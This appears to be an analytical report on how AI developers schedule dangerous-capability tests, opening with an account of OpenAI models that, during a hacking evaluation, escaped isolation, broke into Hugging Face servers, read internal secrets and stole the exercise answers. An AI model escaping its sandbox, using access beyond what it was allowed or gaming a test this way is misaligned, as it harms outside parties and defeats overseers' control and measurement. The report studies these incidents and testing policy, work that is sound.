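In July 2026, an OpenAI test led to a break-in at another company. OpenAI was using an exercise called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. To find the upper limit of their ability, it had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses for customers. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the answers to the exercise. In *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) attributes the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release.

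According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report, the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. About a month before that, an internal team had seen agents going online without permission.

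Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that an outside testing company had set up Meta's test wrongly.

OpenAI probably learned more from the breach than it would have from the score. A model's score is meaningless if it steals the answers, but the company concluded from the breach that the hacking skills it had seen in tests also work in the real world. The breach is a reason to contain tests better, but it doesn't make them less necessary. The cost side of the formula should therefore include the harm a test might do. In the invented example, a 1% chance of doing 300 worth of damage to outsiders would raise the cost to society from 2 to 5. The third test, with a value of 4.3, would no longer be worth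 running until the developer had made it safer.

Containment slowed OpenAI's research. After the breach, OpenAI halted work in its research clusters that let its most advanced models run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. It announced on 18 August that it had also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Much of the work on Astra, the unreleased model it suspected of having reached the Critical level for hacking, was also on hold, including some evaluations that could resume only once they met stricter isolation rules. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

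Astra was not involved in the breach. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. The pause was the first time OpenAI had halted part of its development over safety.

The new rules also made each test more expensive. Automated monitors now have to watch every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing being monitored, though this varies widely between tasks. If computing were the whole cost of the invented test, that cost would rise from 2 to 2.4. The second test in the table would then cost more than the 2.1 it is worth to the developer.

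Delay probably matters more than the extra computing. Business Today reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff couldn't go ahead with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. An alert can also interrupt a test that is already running. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, the evaluation had continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

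### Other pressures to stop

Competition gives developers a reason to test less. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed amount of resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. When the winner takes the whole market, each firm investigates less than a monopolist would, because investigating reduces its chance of winning. Total investigation can still be higher than under a monopoly, since several firms are looking and any one of them may find the problem. The incentive to investigate less is weaker when luck largely decides who wins.

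For AI, the point about the total holds only to the extent that a finding about one company's model is informative about another's. This is plausible when the finding concerns a general skill, such as detecting software flaws, but much less plausible when it concerns a weakness in one company's filters.

Professional model testers provide direct evidence of the race. Some say they now get days instead of weeks with a new model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Good test material can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder hacking test based on serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One leading AI company told him that its model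 could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would have saved the money but shifted the risk to everyone else.

Tests that depend on people have a different problem. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models gave real help in biology. The results were ambiguous, and studies of this kind take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A developer that expects this can reasonably doubt whether the next trial will affect any decision. Such a trial may still be useful as a lower limit, because if an old model gave people substantial help, a stronger successor probably would too.

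Findings can also trigger expensive duties, and the economic models predict that a developer facing such duties would rather not know. Astra is the clearest case, and OpenAI did not behave as the models predict. It ran the tests and published its conclusion on 7 August, the day after reaching it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework then required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, which could delay the release.

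This is good evidence that a developer can test, get an unwelcome answer and act on it. But staying silent would have been unusually risky here. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach, and it could hardly have overlooked an ability like hacking. The case is weaker evidence of what a developer would do about an expensive biology trial if nobody outside the company would notice that it had been skipped.

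Legal exposure is harder to assess. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. They were investigating an actual break-in rather than a high test score, but an investigator would still ask for internal test results and warnings. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Other developers can learn from that admission, but a lawyer suing OpenAI could also quote it.

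Figueroa and colleagues show how the law can make this worse. If a regulator allows products whose harm is unknown but fines firms once the harm is known, investigating can only expose a firm to a fine, so the firm doesn't investigate. If the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown, a firm may investigate to avoid the ban, as long as the fine for a known harm leaves it some profit. Their results concern products that a firm can't easily modify after finding the harm, such as asbestos. An AI developer can usually modify its product by adding filters or restricting access, so a bad finding is more useful to it than to the firm in their model.

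### What keeps developers testing

Liability can also encourage testing. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell show that this gives the firm a reason to learn about the risk, whether or not it has to disclose it. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care. The firms in their model take enough care to avoid paying, so compulsory disclosure again discourages them from learning about the risk.

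Henry and colleagues suggest that liability is one reason aircraft makers face lighter approval than drug companies. US regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests, while a new drug takes about twelve years on average. Two 737 MAXs later crashed within five months of each other, which counts against the lighter approach. With AI, a further problem is that a company can't pay out more than it owns. If an attack killed thousands of people, the damages might bankrupt the developer and still cover only part of the loss. The hypothetical developer with 200 at stake out of 2,000 is in that position.

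Customers want to know what a model can do, so developers have a reason to keep measuring some capabilities even without a safety motive. Cisco, for example, told Axios that it had built its own test for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them. This commercial motive mostly supports testing in areas such as hacking and AI research, where the dangerous skill can also be sold. Few customers need to know how well a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Tests designed to show buyers what a model can do reliably may also miss the rare success that would matter to an attacker.

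Reputation is a stronger force after a public failure. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that keeping a close eye on what agents do was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had until then concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered most dangerous, and has since widened it. But outsiders criticised OpenAI for a failure they could see, whereas hardly anyone will know if a developer skips a test and nothing happens.

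Developers also need test results to plan their safeguards. This is probably the most dependable reason to continue testing, because it serves the company's own schedule. Filters and security take months to build, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability just before launch has to delay or release the model underprotected. Anthropic calls its early policy an "internal forcing function". A model that reached a threshold would need certain protections before launch, so the company built them sooner. Anthropic says the policy led to the filters for chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in May 2025. OpenAI had a similar motive in August 2026, when it continued smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards before restarting the largest run.

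A developer planning safeguards favours tests that show how soon its models will reach the next threshold and whether its current filters work.

Finally, some employees want the testing done and can object if it isn't, though such objections have had mixed results. Figueroa and colleagues cite the departing leader of an OpenAI safety team, who said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, never delivered it, and later disbanded the team. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 2023 despite employees' concerns. Employees can do more with formal powers than by complaining. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, can ask for a deep dive, though it only advises.

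## How testing schedules are set

A written schedule makes testing depend less on employees being willing to ask for it. Developers have used six kinds of trigger for testing: growth in effective compute, elapsed time, a release, a jump in the model's abilities, a change in how people can use the model, and wide use inside the company. The earliest policies relied mainly on compute and elapsed time, and set numerical thresholds for both. Current policies rely much more on events, which someone at the company has to recognise before a test is due.

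### The early numeric rules

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for a full round of dangerous-capability evaluations whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and also every three months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published that December, called for evaluations at every twofold increase. In May 2024, the first version of Google DeepMind's framework aimed to test models for every sixfold increase and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, pointed out that the company had stated this schedule as an aim without committing to it.

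Effective compute is harder to measure than raw compute. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase as the improvement on relevant tasks that it would get by training the earlier model with K times as much compute. It planned to track this during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, using data from areas such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponded roughly to a model two to two and a half times as large.

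A compute trigger works well when models improve because companies train them on more data with more chips. The developer can track compute during training and test before the run ends. But the trigger misses most of what happens after pretraining. When AISI raised the token budget in its hacking tests, the models could complete much longer tasks without further training. When OpenAI changed its own approach in April 2025, its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gave a related reason, which was that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs".

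Anthropic had no measure for the combined effect of better fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds, so it scheduled tests by how long such improvements had had to accumulate. Of the six triggers, elapsed time is the best suited to a model that its developer hasn't changed, since attackers' tools improve anyway. But progress is uneven, so a three-month rule can require a full round of tests when little has happened, or leave a major advance untested for weeks.

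Anthropic missed its own deadline within a year, completing a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It disclosed the delay in October 2024 and said its staff had used the extra time to improve elicitation. It also lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

In the same review, Anthropic admitted two problems that probably mattered more than the three days. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area of risk, Anthropic hadn't explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer mentioned in its policy. It judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. Still, a developer could meet the calendar rule with a test that leaves out step-by-step reasoning, and so underestimate the model's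 capabilities.

The revised rule, which lasted until February 2026, began with a quick preliminary assessment. The company had to run a comprehensive assessment if effective compute had grown fourfold since the last fully tested model, or if six months of other improvements had accumulated. Otherwise, under the policy, "no further testing is necessary", though the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it. Testers also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit the increase in effective compute to less than fourfold until stronger protections were in place. The testing interval therefore depended partly on how close the model was to a threshold, unlike an interval set only by a fixed date or a fixed multiple of compute.

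### How long a safety buffer lasts

The right interval depends on how fast models improve and how large the safety buffer is. If effective compute grows g-fold in a year, a b-fold buffer lasts

12 × ln(b) ÷ ln(g) months.

With tenfold yearly growth, a fourfold buffer lasts about 7.2 months (12 × 1.386 ÷ 2.303). The table gives the same calculation for other growth rates.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Twofold buffer lasts | Fourfold buffer lasts | Sixfold buffer lasts | Growth in six months |
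|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 3-fold |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 9.3 months | 3.2-fold |
| 30-fold | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months | 5.5-fold |
| 81-fold | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 9-fold |

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer that tests every six months stays within a fourfold buffer with about a month to spare. If it grows thirtyfold a year, the developer uses up the buffer in less than five months, and effective compute has grown 5.5-fold by the next test. Anthropic's old rule would have required a test sooner in this case, because the fourfold compute trigger would have come before the six-month date. A developer that relies on the calendar alone would test too late, as would one whose models improve mainly in ways that effective compute doesn't measure.

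The ninefold and 81-fold rates are from an example in Anthropic's current policy of what it would mean for the pace of AI progress to double, and aren't forecasts. But a doubling plausibly due to automated research is one way a model can reach Anthropic's threshold for AI research. If the pace doubled, a developer would have to test twice as often to get the same protection from the same buffer.

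Anthropic's earlier policy said that testing and the resulting decision should ideally take no more than about a month after a model became notably more capable. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, it rises by another third in that month, so a test triggered at a fourfold increase would lead to a decision at about 5.3-fold. That would still be within a sixfold buffer, which would run out around two weeks later.

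Google DeepMind's 2024 plan had no such slack. Its early-warning tests were meant to raise an alert before a model came within a sixfold increase of a critical level, but the planned interval between rounds was also a sixfold increase. A model that just avoided an alert in one round could therefore be almost at the critical level by the next. The plan's other trigger, three months of fine-tuning progress, might have prompted an earlier test, but the published text includes no separate allowance for the time testing takes.

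These calculations also assume that dangerous ability grows fairly smoothly with effective compute. If a model suddenly gains a skill that completes a chain of other skills, a fourfold buffer could be much too small. In 2024, Anthropic thought improvement was smooth enough for rough predictions to pose little risk, but warned that it might need quantitative ones later. In the same revision, it removed the sixfold requirement because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. That is a good reason to distrust the sixfold figure, but the company still has to leave some margin between tests, even if its policy doesn't specify one.

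### Testing early or testing the final model

If the buffer is large enough, a developer can test a *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved during training, and release a later version. The early result leaves time to build filters and improve security. Testing the final model instead avoids having to predict how much the model will improve before launch, but a bad result then comes when a delay is most disruptive. The test also still can't cover better scaffolds that people invent after the release.

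OpenAI ran its 2024 dangerous-capability evaluations of o1 on an earlier checkpoint than the version it released. It did something similar with o3-mini, the next model in the series. The *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, includes results from a near-final checkpoint and notes that exact performance in production may vary with system updates, the final parameters and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

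Differences between the tested checkpoint and the released model may be too small to matter when the model is far below a threshold. But near a threshold, a developer that tests an earlier checkpoint needs to leave a margin for later changes. If it compares the checkpoint's score directly with the danger level, it has no margin and has not tested the model it is selling.

OpenAI's current framework is clearer on this point, saying that evaluations should approximate what an attacker could get out of the "deployment candidate" at its most capable settings. The launched model may still differ slightly from that candidate. A developer can handle this with little extra work by running its resource-intensive tests early, with a margin, and then rerunning the automated tests on the final version. It would need to revisit the resource-intensive tests only if the automated scores had changed.

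### What event triggers catch and miss

#### Releases

A release is the simplest trigger to apply because a company knows when it is launching a model. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model (one of the company's most advanced) that it plans to deploy externally. Google DeepMind requires a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, but it can exempt low-risk deployments, such as access for a few trusted testers.

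If a company launches models often, this trigger can produce more testing than a quarterly rule would. But the tests are of the new model, while older ones may stay on sale without another look. A release trigger also depends on what the company counts as new. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, Google DeepMind's glossary treats different versions as the same model if their basic abilities come from the same foundational training run. A later version can therefore go on sale without another full assessment unless two conditions are both met:

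- The version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
- The company believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

The second condition affects the two routes to clearance differently. If Google DeepMind cleared the original model because it was below the threshold, its case rests on the model's lack of ability, so a large improvement directly weakens that case. If it cleared the model with safeguards, it could decide that they are still sufficient and that the new version doesn't need a full assessment. This is reasonable if the safeguards work as well on the stronger version, but the company needs evidence that they do. For example, a filter designed to catch requests for complete instructions may be less effective on a model that can work out the missing steps from a few innocent-looking questions.

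#### Jumps in ability

Google DeepMind looks at checkpoints after each completed round of post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, to decide whether a new version has improved enough to need full testing. It considers the model's origin and size, the types of data the model handles and the model's scores on general tests. It may also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability evaluations.

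How much a model appears to have improved depends heavily on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose a developer releases five updates, each 20% better than the one before on some measure. No single update is a large improvement, but the last is about 2.5 times as good as the original (1.2⁵). Google DeepMind compares a new version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, so it would count the whole increase since that assessment. Anthropic did the same under its earlier policy. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but doesn't specify which earlier model to compare them with.

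OpenAI normally requires no additional safety measures for a model that it fine-tunes, compresses or distils from one it has placed below its High threshold, unless it has reason to believe the new model is significantly more capable. (Distilling a model means training another, usually smaller one on its answers.) This default makes sense for a compressed copy, which is seldom more capable than the original, but it is riskier for fine-tuning, which can teach a model new skills.

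Any rule based on jumps in ability is circular, because a developer has to measure a model's ability to know whether to measure it more carefully. Scores on general tests will reveal a broad improvement but may not reveal a narrow one, such as better laboratory troubleshooting after training on biology papers. Light versions of the dangerous-capability evaluations would help and take few resources, but Google DeepMind's policy says only that the company "may" run them.

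#### Changes in deployment

A change in how people can use a model may call for new tests even if the model is the same. OpenAI's examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. Such a change calls for new tests when it means the existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. The gpt-oss work shows why this matters, since the version meant for release refused the biology questions that a retrained version answered better than human experts.

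The trigger works only if the developer knows about the change, and usually only if the developer made it. It won't prompt a test if someone steals the weights unnoticed or publishes a much better scaffold. Anthropic's earlier policy required testers to leave headroom in case someone stole the model or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service in the months after testing. The company admitted that the effect of such changes was very difficult to estimate. Headroom for a few months also runs out, so a policy that relies on it needs some kind of schedule for retesting.

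#### Use inside the company

A model can do harm before customers have access to it, especially if the company uses it to write code or run experiments. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that the company deploys only internally, if they substantially increase what its systems can do. When forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, the company also picks a checkpoint to test before the model is finished. OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra, for instance, came from tests of a model it hadn't released.

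Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly. The rule covers automated research and sabotage by the model, but not weapons, where the company's main concern is misuse by outsiders. The 30 days start at the determination rather than when staff begin using the model, so a slow internal assessment delays publication.

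Google DeepMind reviews high-risk internal deployments of models that reach its capability levels for AI research or for stealth and situational awareness. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to protect against misuse by its own staff.

Tests triggered by internal use can still come too late, since the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring, which can catch an agent doing something dangerous. But monitoring can't replace a capability test, because it doesn't measure the limits of what the model can do.

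### The current rules

The table sets the early schedules beside those in force in late 2026.

| Developer | Early schedule | Current schedule | Fixed interval now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: fourfold effective compute or three months | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | Yes, for reports |
| OpenAI | 2023: twofold effective compute | Deployments that might reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report covers | No |
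| Google DeepMind | 2024: sixfold effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress | First external deployment, then versions whose improvement could undermine the case for accepting the risk | No |

Anthropic is the only one of the three that still has a schedule, but it applies to risk reports rather than tests. Each report must describe the evaluations of every model it covers and give the results. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to rerun those tests for each report, so an old result could appear in several reports in a row. But never testing again would be hard to reconcile with the company's promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. An outsider would have to check the test dates to know how much of a report was new.

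A new model could wait about seven months for its first risk report. Each report covers the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after that date would have to wait for the next report, which could come six months after the last one. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, so the long wait mainly affects moderate improvements. Most new models also get a system card.

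For models cleared with safeguards, the most important part of OpenAI's rule is its exemption for risks that an existing safeguards report already addresses. OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards and thinks most deployments will need few new ones, and therefore little new stress-testing. If it's unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations. A reader can therefore work out roughly when OpenAI should test a model, but not how hard the test has to be. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

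Google DeepMind's safety buffer has to last until the next full assessment, but its policy doesn't specify when that assessment will take place or how much progress may come before it. Without one of those figures, an outsider can't calculate whether the buffer is large enough. The company says it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress outpaces the buffer, so it presumably makes its own estimate.

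After a model is cleared with safeguards, the schedule also has to cover reviewing those safeguards and testing for the next threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy was unusually specific about both. When a model needed stronger protections, the company had to run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model hadn't reached the next threshold. It also had to review and re-approve the protections at least once a year. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below, but it dropped that commitment in March 2025 because dangerous abilities didn't fall naturally into levels.

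The current version replaces these separate steps with the risk report, which must assess the safeguards and discuss whether models have crossed any thresholds. OpenAI reviews its safeguards when it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. Google DeepMind may update its safety case after incidents or other findings from monitoring. Both companies' rules work only if the company notices signs of failure, whereas a regular attempt to break the safeguards could find a weakness before an attacker uses it.

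### Why developers dropped fixed intervals

Anthropic's main objection to its three-month rule was that frequent tests took time away from more comprehensive tests and better methods. This fits the evidence on elicitation, since a developer that repeats a weak test four times a year may learn less than one that runs a strong test twice. The company also found that specific methods went out of date. Its first policy specified that testers should use 1% of the computing for elicitation, and the 2024 revision replaced this with a general duty to match the effort an attacker could be expected to make.

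OpenAI said it could now develop and deploy better models more often than ever, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, along with occasional in-depth checks that those tests were still valid.

A fixed interval lets other people check whether a company has kept its promise. Anthropic could admit to being three days late because its rule contained a date. It would be much harder to show that a company had waited too long to decide that a model was "significantly more capable" or that an improvement "could materially undermine" an earlier argument. Anthropic now commissions an outside review, about once a year, of whether it has followed its main procedures. A reviewer can easily check whether a report came out within six months, but whether a model was significantly more capable is a matter of judgement on which the reviewer and the company could disagree.

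Developers also find it easiest to interpret vague triggers generously when a test would be expensive or a bad result would delay a launch, which is when they have the strongest reason to put off testing. A deadline at least forces the company to test or explain publicly why it didn't.

Both arguments allow deadlines and events to be combined. A developer could test when a model is released or improves sharply and also set a maximum time between tests, shortening it as progress speeds up. It could avoid Anthropic's original problem by running automated tests at every deadline and uplift trials and other slow studies less often. Anthropic's old schedule, which was based on both compute and elapsed time, came close to this, and its present risk reports keep part of it. Current policies don't set a maximum age for the test results themselves.

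## Models below a threshold: what is tested again, and what is skipped

Developers also apply old results to new models. If a company has cleared a strong model and believes a new one is no stronger, it can argue that the earlier clearance covers both and skip the most expensive tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, Anthropic argued that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. It made the same argument in the cards for Claude Sonnet 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July.

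Anthropic sells its models in classes. Opus models are generally more capable than Sonnet models and cost more. Another class ranks above both, and the company releases it under two names. Fable, for the general public, has filters that block many requests about biology and hacking. Mythos, for vetted organisations, is the same model with looser filters.

In biology, the open question for all these models was whether they reached CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for *novel* chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for scarce world-class experts. Anthropic judged every model to be below this threshold and approved them with safeguards for the lower one, CB-1, which concerns known weapons.

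### When an earlier result covers a new model

A developer can safely carry a result over if

ability of the cleared model + the most by which the new model could exceed it < threshold.

Suppose, on an invented scale, that the threshold is 100 and the cleared model is at 90. If the new model seems to be at 60, testers could be wrong by 30 points and it would still be no more capable than the cleared model. If the new model also seems to be at 90, but that estimate could be off by 15 points, it could be at 105, so the developer needs to test it directly.

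Mythos 5, the model Anthropic used for comparison from June onwards, was close to the threshold for novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026), published on 9 June and reproduced online as *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold under its old wording. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on that model's card, points out that the threshold used to cover models that significantly help threat actors. In spring 2026, Anthropic narrowed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy and a clarification in the system card. thezvi considers it a weakening, because the new wording assumes that a shortage of top experts is the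 only obstacle that matters.

### Sonnet 5: a clear gap

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 states which tests the company skipped. Because the model didn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities, Anthropic ran only automated tests for biology, on several snapshots and a helpful-only version. It held no expert red-teaming sessions or uplift trials, and did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons. On novel weapons, it repeated its conclusion about Opus 4.8, which it judged to be about as capable as Sonnet 5. On automated AI research, it carried over its conclusion about Mythos 5 and didn't survey its staff again.

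The scores mostly justify this. The table compares Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5 on one biology test and five AI research tasks, and includes Opus 5's results from a month later.

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images (experts average 0.22) | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Speeding up a hard piece of low-level code | 285 times | 449 times | 431 times |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 26 times | 69 times | 70 times |
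| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 19.9 | 31.3 | 29.6 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 76% | 81% | 85% |
| Forecasting (error, so lower is better) | 5.80 | 5.68 | 4.51 |

Sonnet 5 is behind Mythos 5 in every row, often by a wide margin. An uplift trial probably would not have shown that Sonnet 5 was more dangerous.

The claim about novel weapons depends on a longer series of inferences. Anthropic reused its conclusion about Opus 4.8, whose card had argued that that model was no more capable than a stronger one. Small errors could add up, but the direct comparison with Mythos 5 limits that risk.

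Sonnet 5's results also show how unreliable a single score can be. On one of two long virology tasks, it scored 0.79, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, while the older Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. Sonnet 5 skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewarded, and limits on an outside database stopped it from completing three subtasks. Anthropic didn't treat the lower score as a real loss of ability, and kept the safeguards for known weapons.

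### Opus 5: the harder case

Anthropic again ran only automated biology tests for Opus 5, released on 24 July, although it had a much smaller gap to rely on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that it did so because Opus 5 didn't push the frontier beyond Mythos 5. More generally, Anthropic says it may leave out uplift trials for such models because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

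The automated results don't put Opus 5 below Mythos 5:

| Biology test | Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Higher, 0.59 against 0.56 |
| Designing RNA sequences | About equal, with a higher median and less variation |
| Predicting how well RNA sequences work | Higher median |
| The same RNA tasks, with reports on earlier attempts to learn from | Slightly lower on every measure but one |
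| Predicting which modified virus shells will assemble | Equal or higher in all five set-ups |

The RNA tasks are the most informative of these because Dyno Therapeutics, which designed them, had already given them to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. A model gets measurements from an unidentified set of RNA sequences and two hours to work out what makes a sequence score well. Opus 5's average over eight attempts was above the 75th percentile of the human participants in both design and prediction. In one attempt, it predicted the properties of the best sequences more accurately than the top human. The virus-shell test uses a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The data for both tests are unpublished, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

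Anthropic ranked Opus 5 lower because of a different experiment, in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project by itself. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to another that is almost identical.

Mythos 5 did this once and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. In one run, it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work, as it had in other tasks.

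This experiment is closer to real research than a set of questions, but it's a weak basis for ranking two models. If the models were equally good and only one of the three runs was going to succeed, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was Mythos 5's. The other model's two failures in two attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 78%.

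Anthropic may also have underestimated the released model on the protein project, because it relied on the failures of an early snapshot. For the automated tests, by contrast, it reported the highest score from any snapshot, to estimate the most the model could do. Getting stuck in a loop may also be easier to fix than a lack of knowledge. The attackers in Anthropic's scenario are a well-resourced team, and a member could notice that the model had stalled and tell it to move on.

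Other evidence supports Anthropic's ranking. Opus 5 fell slightly behind Mythos 5 when both could learn from earlier attempts at the RNA tasks, which is consistent with Opus 5 being weaker at long projects. Automated tests still clearly separate the two models in hacking. On a test of browser flaws, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits and Mythos 5 produced 132, though a gap in hacking doesn't show a gap in biology. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, also considers the model weaker than Mythos in biology and hacking, partly because Anthropic avoided training it in those areas.

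The main problem is that Anthropic skipped the human-run tests because it judged Opus 5 to be weaker than Mythos 5, when those tests were the best way to check that judgment. The two models had scored about the same on the automated tests, so the decision depended on three runs of one experiment.

A different answer could also have changed Opus 5's safeguards. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 generation wider biological safeguards, which restrict research that could serve both medicine and weapons, but gave Opus 5 only the protections that Opus 4.8 had. If expert testers had found Opus 5 as useful as Mythos 5, Anthropic would have had a good reason to widen Opus 5's safeguards, even with both models below the novel-weapons threshold. By the value-of-information test, that is enough to make an expert exercise worth considering.

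These narrower protections became more important in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, and Opus 5 answers the blocked requests instead. Opus 5 has its own filters for weapons-related requests, so attackers don't get unfiltered help this way. But Anthropic is relying on its July ranking for requests it doesn't want its strongest model to answer.

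### What human testers added for Mythos 5.1

Less than six weeks after Opus 5, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it had tested much more thoroughly than Opus 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging the biological risk of a Mythos-class model. It doesn't explain why they were sufficient for an Opus model with nearly the same scores, apart from the extra evidence of the protein project.

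Anthropic had internal and outside experts use a helpful-only version of the new model to plan catastrophic scenarios, then rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model equal or lower. Two chemists found the new model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third found it almost useless and gave it a 0. Nobody gave either model a 4, which means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

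A second exercise tested the same ability in a harmless setting. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

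This result is some evidence against the claim that Mythos 5.1 can't replace scarce experts. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. But the specialists still caught technical problems that the model had missed, such as a trade-off between several resistance genes, and a written crop protection plan is far from a working weapon.

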